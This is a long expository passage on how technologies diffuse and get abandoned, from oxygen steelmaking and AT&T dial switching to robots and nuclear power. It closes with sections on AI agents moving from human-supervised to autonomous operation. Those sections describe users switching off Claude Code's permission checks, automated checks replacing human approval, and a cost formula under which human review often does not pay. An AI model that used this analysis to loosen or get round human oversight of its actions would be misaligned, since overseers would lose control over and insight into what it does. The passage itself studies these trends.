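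In Stokey's summary, Comin and Mestieri found that arrival lags are shorter for later technologies, but differences in intensity of use have grown. *How do new technologies diffuse*, an update for the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including newer ones in computing and sustainable energy. In the update, the average lag is 41 years, and intensity in developing economies is 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. New technologies therefore reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but a country may still do most of its work without a technology decades after it arrives.

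Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve once the data include how intensively people use them. Electricity use per person, for example, can keep rising long after every town has a connection. It has no obvious ceiling, so a 10–90 time, which measures the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, means little.

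### Oxygen steelmaking

Comparing one process across several countries shows more clearly why some industries changed faster. In 1967 the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London invited other European institutes to join such a study, which became Nabseth and Ray (1974), *The Diffusion of New Industrial Processes*. It followed *The Diffusion of New Technology*, a study of ten processes in nine industries.

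Oxygen steelmaking is the process researchers have compared most widely. The steelmaker blows pure oxygen into molten iron to burn off the carbon, which takes well under an hour, compared with many hours in the older open-hearth furnace. The Austrian company Voest opened the first commercial plant in 1952, according to *Company Size, Age and Innovation Activity in the Steel Industry* (Maly, 1987). George Ray judged that the process was approaching maturity by the late 1960s, and by the early 1980s, about 30 years after the first plant opened, it had displaced practically everything except electric furnaces.

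The process needs a supply of molten iron, so Maly counted only companies with their own blast furnaces. He also left out makers of special steels, who preferred electric furnaces. The same diffusion would look slower and less complete if measured against all steel companies.

In a 1974 worldwide study, Meyer and Herregat concluded that objective economic conditions explained most of the differences between national industries, and that management styles and motivation explained some of the rest. Growth could be one such condition, because a fast-growing industry can change over by building new plants instead of scrapping old ones. An observer might therefore blame managers in a slow-growing country for lagging even if they chose oxygen furnaces for every new plant.

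### From telephone operators to automatic switches

Early telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919, and replaced its last local operators, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why the switch to machines took so long. AT&T had money and capable managers, and it made its own equipment. It also had a strong motive to automate, since operators were more than half of its workforce.

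Dial service covered 32 percent of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940. The log-odds rose by 0.116 a year, which implies a 10–90 time of 38 years. The Depression slowed adoption in that decade, but Feigenbaum and Gross consider both it and the war too short to explain the overall delay.

AT&T held off on automatic switches because its trials in the early 1900s showed no real savings and no better service. According to the Richmond Fed, AT&T's managers also valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers do the dialing. Independent companies were quicker to buy Strowger's system, especially for rural exchanges that couldn't easily staff a switchboard all night. AT&T began recommending automatic switches for large cities in 1917, once they matched operators in speed and accuracy.

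By then AT&T had built its business around operators, who timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know how to reach someone. Dial service required new telephones, directories, accounting methods and sometimes buildings. Callers in large cities also asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters next to the digits.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such links can block automation. Suppose that automating a task saves 10 cents a call, and that doing two linked tasks the same way, both by hand or both by machine, saves 15 cents. If switching and billing together cost 85 cents by hand, automating only the switching saves 10 cents but loses the 15 cents from matching, so the cost rises to 90 cents. Automating both cuts it to 65 cents. The company therefore shouldn't automate switching alone, even if the machine is free. It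 has to wait until all the parts are ready and then change everything at once.

This explains why adoption started late better than it explains why it took so long to complete. For the later decades, Feigenbaum and Gross emphasize the size of the local market. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest.

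A town with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Suppose an automatic exchange costs F a year and saves s for each possible connection. It breaks even at about √(2F/s) subscribers. If F/s falls by 10 percent a year, the break-even size falls by about 5 percent a year. In the earlier probit example with γ = 2, this slower fall would double the 10–90 time from 22 years to 44.

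The formula probably exaggerates, because operators handled only the calls people actually made. From 1902 to 1937, the number of American telephones grew about tenfold, but the number of calls grew only sixfold. Still, big exchanges were clearly harder to run by hand. Rising wages and a shortage of operators also appear in AT&T's records. But cities where more young women had jobs did not get dial service earlier, which suggests that AT&T's own growing need for operators mattered more than a generally tight labor market.

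AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so it may have had little reason to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let it raise prices to pay for new equipment, which encouraged investment. They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991, under different rules. But state-owned monopolies ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show how competition would have affected the pace. The independents' early purchases suggest that at least some of the delay before 1919 was specific to AT&T.

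Switching machines replaced only some operators. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half when dial service began, whereas AT&T's engineers had forecast a reduction of 70 to 80 percent. Operators still handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that young women who entered the labor market later were just as likely to have jobs, because clerical and service work grew. But women who had been operators when dial arrived were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work ten years later.

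Other machines that replaced people also required changes to the organizations or equipment around them. When the U.S. Internal Revenue Service switched from processing tax returns by hand to using computers in the 1960s, it needed a new system of taxpayer numbers and had to move work from branches to central offices. Cranes could replace dockworkers only after shipping companies and ports had invested in containers, new ships and new docks. Automatic washing machines, by contrast, required few other changes to replace hand laundering.

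### Machine tools and robots

A numerically controlled machine tool cuts metal by following coded instructions instead of a machinist's hand movements. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated one in 1952. Later versions used a computer, and about 25 percent of the British engineering plants that Karshenas and Stoneman studied had adopted them by 1980, 28 years after the demonstration and 12 years after the start of the study's data. Maly cites research which found that many small and medium-sized Swedish engineering firms lacked the money and technical skill to adopt numerical control, robots and computer-aided design early.

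Industrial robots have spread through plants even more slowly. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization, notes that the first one, Unimate, entered service in 1961. Sixty years later, 12 percent of American manufacturing establishments used robots. In transportation equipment, which includes cars, the figure was 31 percent. Because most establishments are small, these percentages understate the share of output that comes from plants with robots.

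The number of factory robots is growing quickly. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted 5 million in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and the federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029. China installed 354,000 in 2025, about nine times as many as the United States.

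Countries rank differently by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The federation's *Press Releases* (2026) put South Korea first at 1,066, or about one robot for every nine workers, followed by Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. The world average is 152. An earlier release, reprinted as I-Connect007's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, gives 307 for the United States, 241 for Canada, 166 for China and 62 for Mexico.

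China's figure had been 470 in a previous edition, according to Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016*. It fell because the federation switched to updated Chinese labor statistics, which include far more workers. China went from well above the American density to about half of it, though its factories had not removed any robots.

Wages probably explain part of the gap between countries. Stokey points out that countries buy equipment from the same suppliers at similar prices, but labor-saving machines are worth less where labor is cheap. If a robot costs $20,000 a year and replaces one worker, it saves money where that worker costs $50,000 a year but not where the worker costs $10,000. If the lower wage grows by 7 percent a year, it will reach the robot's cost in about ten years. This explanation fits the difference between the United States and Mexico but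 not South Korea's lead over the United States, since Korean wages are not higher.

South Korea's large electronics and car industries help to explain that case. Suppose that car plants everywhere use 1,000 robots per 10,000 workers and other factories use 100. A country with 20 percent of its factory workers in car plants would have a density of 280, and a country with 5 percent would have 145, even though plants of the same type are equally automated in both. In Brazil, the car industry accounted for more than all of the 38 percent rise in robot installations in 2025.

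The evidence that ageing and policy speed adoption is weaker. The federation expects ageing populations and labor shortages to raise demand, but Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations, installed 19 percent fewer robots in 2025. This doesn't refute the idea, because a single year's installations mostly reflect the investment cycle. In Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), the federation's president credits China's success to a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. But the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries bought 72 percent of China's new robots, and they might have bought many of them without the strategy.

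### The record side by side

The table combines these figures with speeds from earlier sections. The range for Mansfield's twelve innovations comes from Stokey, and the figures for computers at work come from Goldschlag.

| Technology | Starting point | What the figure counts | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | 10% in 1936 | Corn acreage | 10–90 time of 4.3 years |
| Mansfield's twelve innovations, U.S. | First firm's use | Major firms using it at all | Half in 0.9 to 15 years, 7.8 on average |
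| Diesel locomotives, U.S. | 10% of each railroad's fleet | Locomotives within a railroad | 10–90 time of 9 years on average |
| Electricity, North Carolina cotton mills | 5% in 1905 | Mills using any | 10–90 time of about 20 years |
| Electric motors, U.S. factories | First use, probably 1883 | Horsepower | Half in about 35 years; 10–90 time over 36 years |
| Automatic switching, AT&T | Invention in 1889; first AT&T use in 1919 | Share of the system on dial | Half in 48 or 18 years; 10–90 time of about 38 years |
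| Oxygen steelmaking, worldwide | First plant in 1952 | Steelmaking outside electric furnaces | Nearly complete in about 30 years |
| Computer-controlled machine tools, Britain | Start of data in 1968 | Plants using any | 25% in 12 years |
| Industrial robots, U.S. | First use in 1961 | Manufacturing establishments using any | 12% in 60 years |
| Computers at work, U.S. | 25% in 1984 | Employed adults | From 25% to 50% in 13 years |

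Some measures count first users and others count how much of the work has switched to the new technology, so a single average would not be useful.

### Successes, puzzles and start dates

Every technology in the table succeeded, or at least survived, because historians rarely plot the diffusion of a machine that almost nobody bought. Suppose inventors introduce ten technologies. Four reach half their market in 10 years, two reach it in 40 years and four never do. A historian writing after 20 years would find four successes that took an average of 10 years, and one writing after 50 years would find six that took an average of 20. An investor could not learn from either average that a new technology had a 40 percent chance of reaching half its market within 10 years.

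This bias makes diffusion look too fast, but another makes it look too slow. Economists have written a great deal about tractors, factory motors and telephone switches because these seemed puzzlingly slow to spread. Feigenbaum and Gross mention that vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the middle of the twentieth century without much change in medical practice. Such cases attract fewer studies of delay because there is little to explain.

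Historians also choose the start date knowing which early machine turned out to matter. In 1889 nobody could have known whether Strowger's switch or some later design would eventually replace the operators. A forecaster looking at a laboratory prototype should compare it with earlier prototypes, including those that led nowhere, and measure the lags from invention. For a product that already works well and is on sale, the time from first commercial use is a better guide. Measuring from the prototype for one technology and from the first reliable product for another can produce an error of 30 years, as it would with AT&T.

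The 10–90 time does not require a start date, but it depends on the assumed ceiling. If all American factories could eventually use robots, diffusion had barely passed 10 percent of its ceiling by 2021. If only 15 percent ever will, it had already reached 80 percent of its ceiling.

### Has diffusion sped up?

Diffusion between countries has probably sped up. Arrival lags have shortened, and Comin and colleagues found that differences between countries in the use of a given technology shrank by an average of 4 percent a year, which halves a gap in about 17 years. The rate was three times as high for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

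Part of an apparent speed-up can arise because the data end before newer technologies have reached every country. Suppose every technology reaches countries at a steady rate between 5 and 85 years after its invention, so the average lag is always 45 years. For a technology that is only 25 years old, researchers can observe only the arrivals between years 5 and 25, which have an average lag of 15 years. A simple comparison of old and new technologies would then show a large acceleration that never happened. Comparing only the first 25 years of each technology would remove this error. This error is less of a problem for the finding on convergence, which uses differences between countries that have the technology as well as arrival dates.

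The record within one country is mixed. Goldschlag reports that the share of adults using social media rose from 5 percent to over 40 percent between 2005 and 2010, which implies a 10–90 time of less than nine years if everyone eventually joins. Hybrid corn took half as long in Iowa in the 1930s. The share of Americans using a computer at work took 13 years to double from 25 percent. Electric motors went from 25 percent of factory horsepower to more than half in the ten years after 1909, and at its 1930s pace, AT&T's dial system would have gone from 25 to 50 percent in under ten years. These figures measure different things, but they don't suggest that workplaces now adopt new equipment much faster than they did a century ago.

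Comin and Hobijn studied technologies that mostly began in rich countries and spread from there. They found that a country adopted faster if it had more human capital, was more open to trade and already used the technology's predecessors, and that its type of government also mattered. They attribute the faster diffusion between countries since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in these respects. If they are right, much of the acceleration came from lagging countries catching up, which gives little reason to expect faster diffusion among firms in a country that already had schools, trade and the earlier technology.

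## When adopters give a technology up

In the epidemic and Bass models, a firm that adopts a technology keeps it forever, so the share of users can only rise. Real adopters often give a technology up, which Rogers (1983) calls *discontinuance*. *Diffusion of Innovations* describes a survey of Wisconsin farmers in which about as many gave up an innovation in a given year as took it up for the first time.

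### How abandonment lowers the ceiling

Suppose that non-users learn from users as in the epidemic model, and that each year a fraction d of the users stops using the technology. Then

dP/dt = bP(1 − P) − dP.

Growth stops when b(1 − P) = d, which gives a ceiling of

K = 1 − d/b.

Substituting K into the equation makes the right side (b − d)P(1 − P/K), so the curve is still logistic, with a slope of b − d. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, the ceiling is 80 percent and the 10–90 time is 11 years. If no firm gave the technology up, the ceiling would be 100 percent and the 10–90 time would be 8.8 years. At the 80 percent ceiling, 8 percent of the industry gives the technology up each year and another 8 percent adopts it. A researcher who saw only the total number of users might conclude that the technology doesn't suit a fifth of firms, although in this model every firm tries it sooner or later.

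If an accident raises d from 0.1 to 0.3, the ceiling drops to 40 percent and use starts to fall at a rate of 16 percentage points a year. If the scare lasts three years, use falls from 80 percent to 55 percent, then takes more than five years to get back to 76 percent. If d stays above b, use declines towards zero. An accident probably also makes the remaining users less persuasive, which lowers b, and halving b lowers the ceiling as much as doubling d.

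The equation treats a firm that has quit as just as easy to persuade as one that has never tried the technology. If firms that quit never return, the technology dies out even without an accident. With b = 0.5 and d = 0.1, use would peak at 48 percent and then decline towards zero, even though nearly every firm would eventually have tried it. Long-run use therefore depends heavily on whether disappointed firms will reconsider the technology when it improves.

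### Replacement and disenchantment

Rogers distinguishes *replacement*, or giving up a technology for a better one, from *disenchantment*, or giving it up because it performs badly. Engineers who replaced their slide rules with pocket calculators, for example, moved to a more advanced tool rather than back to pencil and paper. A fall in the use of one machine may therefore mean that automation is still advancing.

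Replacement can also be partial. By the end of the roughly 17 months that Coleman and his colleagues studied, 70 percent of the doctors were prescribing tetracycline, but only 22 percent had stopped using the two older drugs of the same family.

Late adopters are more likely to quit than early ones. Rogers cites an Ohio study in which discontinuance ranged from 14 percent among the earliest farmers to adopt to 40 percent among the last. In a Canadian study the range was 18 to 37 percent. If these figures count everyone who ever quit, the gap would be wider at equal lengths of use, because the early farmers had more years in which to quit. Rogers argues that late adopters have less education and money, so they more often misuse an innovation or find that it doesn't fit their budget. A forecaster who estimates d from the first users will therefore tend to set the ceiling too high.

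Governments can also force users to stop. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency banned the insecticide DDT in 1972, and a ban on feeding the drug DES to cattle followed. In 1954 Rogers had interviewed 148 Iowa farmers about new farm chemicals, including DES. One refused them all, saying they killed the earthworms and songbirds in his fields. Rogers classified him as a laggard but later conceded that the farmer had been wiser than the experts.

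### Quitting because others quit

In *Jumping Ship*, Greve (1995) examined whether abandonment can spread from firm to firm, as adoption does, by following American radio stations as they dropped the easy listening format. Greve found that stations were influenced most by those they could easily observe, and that companies owning stations in several cities carried the change from one market to another.

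Common ownership makes it hard to infer imitation, because a head office may have ordered all its stations to switch. A change in what advertisers wanted would also have affected many stations at once. But managers seem to have acted partly on guesses about the future. According to Edison Research (2007), when cities lost their only easy listening station in 1989, sales or operators' predictions were as much the reason as the available audience.

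Contagious quitting changes the model. If non-users influence users just as users influence non-users, the quitting rate is e(1 − P) instead of a constant d, and

dP/dt = (b − e)P(1 − P).

The intermediate ceiling disappears. The technology spreads to everyone if b is larger than e and dies out if b is smaller, so a small change in opinion can reverse the outcome.

Copying others can also lead adopters to be disappointed and quit. In *Fool's Gold* (2001), Hayagreeva Rao, Greve and Gerald Davis studied which Nasdaq companies stock analysts chose to cover. Analysts tended to start covering a company when others had recently done so. Those who followed the crowd were more likely to overestimate the company's profits and later drop it. This fits the theory of information cascades, in which firms that join a mistaken cascade discover the mistake only by using the technique. But analysts may also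 crowd into companies whose success is about to fade, in which case even those who decided independently would be disappointed.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the largest technology that many countries have turned against. In the United States, the reversal began before the first major accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered between 1974 and 1978.

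Growth in demand for electricity had slowed by then, and reactors were costing far more than planned. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 had cost about twice their original estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 nearly four times. Utilities finished most of the earlier group before the accident. The accident added to the later group's overrun, because regulators then required changes to plants under construction.

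Few working American reactors closed because of the accident at Three Mile Island. Salter's rule explains why, because most of the cost of nuclear power goes into building the plant, and a finished reactor is cheap to run. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island went back into service in 1985. Exelon closed it in 2019 because the reactor was losing money. Constellation, which later took over the plant from Exelon, agreed in 2024 to reopen it and sell the power to Microsoft.

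After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990, while France kept its own. Countries also responded differently to the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. It had stopped them all by May 2012 and restarted only 14 by the end of 2024. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. China stopped approving new plants for about a year and a half, then built more than any other country.

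France and Germany heard the same news, so the accidents alone can't explain the difference. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had only postponed the closures in 2010. It also had plenty of coal-fired plants to fall back on. France had little fossil fuel of its own and got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors.

Worldwide, reactors produced slightly more electricity in 2024 than in 2006, the previous record year. Yet nuclear power's share of electricity fell from about 17.5 percent in 1996 to 9 percent, because other sources grew faster. Governments have recently become more favorable to nuclear power, and more than twenty countries pledged in 2023 to work towards tripling capacity by 2050, but cost remains an obstacle. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024 cost more than $30 billion, over twice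 the original estimate.

### Driverless taxis and customer service

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Driverless taxis stayed in use in San Francisco throughout, because Cruise's rival Waymo kept carrying passengers there.

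Some companies have reversed cuts in customer service staff. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then withdrew the cuts and admitted it had misjudged the need for staff. Both companies kept using AI, so a count of adopters would not change. Newspapers report such reversals because they are surprising, so these cases are weak evidence of how common reversals are.

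### How often firms drop AI systems

S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production had risen from 17 to 42 percent. According to CIO Dive (2025), the survey covered more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe, who named cost, data privacy and security as the main obstacles.

A project that a company scraps before putting it into regular use is a failed trial, not a discontinuance. The average organization scrapped 46 percent of its projects after the proof of concept, so one that started ten would still put about five into use. S&P Global also reports that among organizations investing in AI, the share with generative AI in production rose from 41 to 60 percent in a year. One would expect more failed trials when many more firms are trying a technology.

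The U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey comes closer to measuring abandonment. In *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*, Wilkins reported that AI use at firms with more than 250 employees fell from nearly 14 percent in mid-June 2025 to under 12 percent in August. Some of the drop may be sampling error, but if all of it was real, about one in seven of the firms using AI quit within two months, and more if other firms took it up in that time.

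Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts AI use among larger firms at about 37 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. The Census Bureau had switched to a broader question, about AI use in any business function, in November 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Federal Reserve's figures imply that the share for all firms rose from just under 10 percent before the change to 18 percent after it. If the new wording also doubled the share for large firms, that share would have reached only about 24 percent. Large firms' use therefore probably grew, unless the wording affected their answers more than those of small firms.

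These are all net figures. Overall use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December to May, which could mean that almost no firms quit or that new adopters kept replacing those that did. Researchers would have to follow the same firms over time to tell which.

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied why organizations abandon AI systems. In a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, they found 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them after the system was in use. Ethical concerns such as bias or privacy contributed to 81 of the 91, and lack of resources to only four. They also surveyed people who work on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects. Most of these ended before deployment, usually because of technical difficulties, organizational problems or a shortage of money, time or skills. The reasons differ mainly because the database collects public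 scandals. The survey had only 28 usable responses, too few to estimate how often projects fail.

Some firms may give up too soon. Among the American manufacturers that McElheran and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI that survived the initial dip in productivity later grew faster. A manager who judged the system in its first year might drop one that would have proved worthwhile. But the average for survivors leaves out plants that closed, perhaps because their AI never worked. The study also found that about half the productivity loss at older plants was associated with their giving up management practices that had previously served them well.

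### When a failure only causes delay

British authorities grounded the Comet, the first jet airliner, in 1954 after two of them broke up in flight. Investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. Passenger airships never recovered from the Hindenburg fire of 1937. Both failures were widely publicized, so publicity alone doesn't explain why only the jet recovered. Engineers could fix the jet, which was much faster than the piston airliners it competed with. Airships were slow, and long-range airplanes were about to take over their ocean routes.

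Publicity affects how quickly users react. Everyone hears about a crash at once, so many users may quit together and regulators may step in. When an office system works badly, each firm must find out for itself. In a survey of 1,303 respondents at organizations with revenue of at least $50 million, Gartner (2026) found that about 11 percent didn't know what their function, such as finance or marketing, had spent on AI in 2025. They can hardly tell whether the spending was worthwhile. Despite widespread disappointment, 85 percent of functional leaders planned to spend more in 2026. When few people notice a failure, firms may therefore keep using a poor system, but they are also less likely to abandon a promising one in a panic.

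Adopters can also give up a technology more easily while the old method still exists. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts within about a month by offering the affected employees their jobs back. AT&T could not have returned to manual switching so easily after removing its switchboards and dismissing its operators, and it would probably have responded to a serious fault in the dial exchanges by repairing them. Keeping the old method available also makes firms more willing to try a new technology, as the option value of waiting implies.

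An order to stop applies only where the authority that issued it has power. Chappidi and Singh excluded many cases from their count because the system had come back into use. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, where one had killed a pedestrian in 2018, but later continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants and kept the rest. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. In the epidemic model, a local halt leaves users elsewhere who can show that the technology works, so adoption can resume when the halt ends. Many of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed expected their organizations to return to abandoned projects, for instance when employees had more time.

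## How fast autonomous AI could replace human-supervised operation

A law firm might first use AI to improve letters that its lawyers write, later have it write whole letters for a lawyer to check, and later still send the letters without anyone reading them. These changes follow three separate curves: the use of AI, the delegation of whole tasks to it, and the removal of human review. Only the removal of review replaces human-supervised operation with autonomous operation. In human-supervised operation, a person approves, monitors or can step into a machine's decisions as they are made, whereas in autonomous operation no person reviews each decision.

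The best data are on use and come from national surveys of firms and workers. Data on delegation come mainly from AI companies' own records. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that "directive" conversations, in which a user hands over a complete task with little back-and-forth, rose in eight months from 27 to 39 percent of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They checked that a change in the mix of tasks did not cause the rise, though a change in who uses Claude might have.

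After adjusting for differences in tasks, Appel and colleagues found that people were more likely to delegate complete tasks to Claude in countries where it was less widely used. Wide use in a country is therefore poor evidence that its people have handed work over to AI.

Only scattered records exist of people ceasing to review AI's work, and most cover programmers, driverless taxis and a few medical pilot programs. American workers spend about 5.2 percent of their hours using generative AI. If they delegated whole tasks in 39 percent of that time, and nobody checked a quarter of the results, unreviewed AI work would take up roughly 0.5 percent of working hours. If nobody checked any of the delegated work, the figure would be 2 percent. Both estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, because their inputs come from different groups of people and hours of use understate how much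 an agent does alone.

### The case for decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. A much better model can appear suddenly, but someone still has to turn it into a product, and firms have to change how they work.

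Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors' own diagnoses.

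Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow learning is self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. They add that much of what organizations know is not written down, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to learn by its own trial and error.

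*AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but rejects the view that AI is merely a new tool. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted the mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help, but they still expected slow effects on jobs. They also criticized Google's account of agents that had built an operating system for about $900, because Google did not clearly say whether people had approved, restarted or fixed anything during the final run.

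Their forecast of decades does not cover human approval of individual actions. They think requiring a person to approve every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins. They expect people to keep control in other ways, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic shutoffs. Their argument implies that approval of each action could disappear early in work where AI is already useful.

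### The case for years

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. The share of American employees using it at work rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 40 percent two years later. They give three reasons, none of which applied to factory owners who wanted electric motors in 1900: AI is useful for many things, it runs on computers that firms already have, and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training.

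Customers are also paying for AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Growth has since slowed. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier.

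Software is the strongest case. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity by coding agents more than doubled within months after late 2025, according to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold each year. Claude was writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

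AI may also help firms adopt it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI could work out how to use itself in new settings, as skilled workers did for earlier technologies. An agent could connect old databases, for instance, or rewrite a company's procedures. Suppose that reorganizing a firm takes five years, and that AI makes four fifths of the work ten times faster. The reorganization would then take 1.4 years, including one year for the work that AI could not speed up. How much AI can speed up its own adoption is probably the most important disagreement between the two camps, because Narayanan and Kapoor think that people and institutions set the pace.

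### Two slopes and their limits

Bonney and colleagues found that American firms expected AI use to rise from 18 to 22 percent within six months. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the log-odds would rise from −1.52 to −1.27, or by 0.50 a year. At that rate, AI use would take 8.8 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent.

That number depends heavily on its assumptions. If the share reached 21 percent instead of 22, the 10–90 time would be 11.5 years, and at 23 percent it would be 7.1. If the share reached 22 percent but only half of firms ever used AI, it would be 6.6 years. The 22 percent was also expected rather than measured. The curve includes any use of AI, so it could reach 100 percent while people still checked every result.

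Anthropic's figures for its own research imply a far steeper curve. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led under 1 percent of its AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. If the starting share was exactly 1 percent, the log-odds rose from −4.60 to −1.05 in six months, which gives a 10–90 time of 7.4 months. If that trend continued, the share would reach 90 percent by about February 2027.

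There are several reasons not to extend it. Small errors matter a lot near zero, where going from 0.1 to 1 percent adds as much to the log-odds as going from 50 to 91 percent. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers one company, whose staff know the technology unusually well, whereas a national curve would combine many firms that start at different dates. The remaining tasks may also be harder. Finally, Claude did all this work under human supervision, so it could come to lead 100 percent of the research while humans still supervised all of it.

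### Programmers who stop approving

Some of the best evidence on users letting AI act without review comes from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. By default, it used to ask users for permission before many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier study, new users let the agent do everything without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

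By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. If it follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, that growth rate at the midpoint implies a slope of 2.1 per year and a rise from 10 to 90 percent in about two years.

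Diffusion can also happen all at once if a supplier changes a default setting. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic replaced requests for the user's approval with an automated check for new sessions on its individual and team plans, except where users had already chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

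Anthropic compared the two methods by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automated check caught it 89 percent of the time. The testers blocked only six commands that the automated check would have let through.

These results can be put into a simple break-even formula. Let c be the cost of having a person review an action, p the chance that the action is dangerous, d the share of dangerous actions that only the reviewer would catch, and L the loss that each would cause. Review pays if

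pdL > c.

Suppose that reviewing an action costs $1 of a programmer's time and that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. With no other safeguard, the reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous actions (d = 0.136), so review is worth its cost if a dangerous action would cause a loss of more than about $7,400. With the automated check, the reviewer catches only an additional six dangerous actions in 1,053, and the break-even loss rises to about $175,000. A good automated check therefore greatly widens the range of work for which human review isn't worth its cost.

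The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so people working on their own projects would probably read more carefully. Real users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude proposed, which suggests that they pay attention to larger decisions. Several companies that use the automated check still have engineers review the finished code. Approval of single actions is disappearing, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

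*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked developers about giving coding agents more autonomy. Reliability was mentioned by 66 percent, and 59 percent asked for at least one of three safeguards: limits on what the agent may do, a view of what it is doing, and a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to set the limits "without having to supervise every action."

### Driverless taxis

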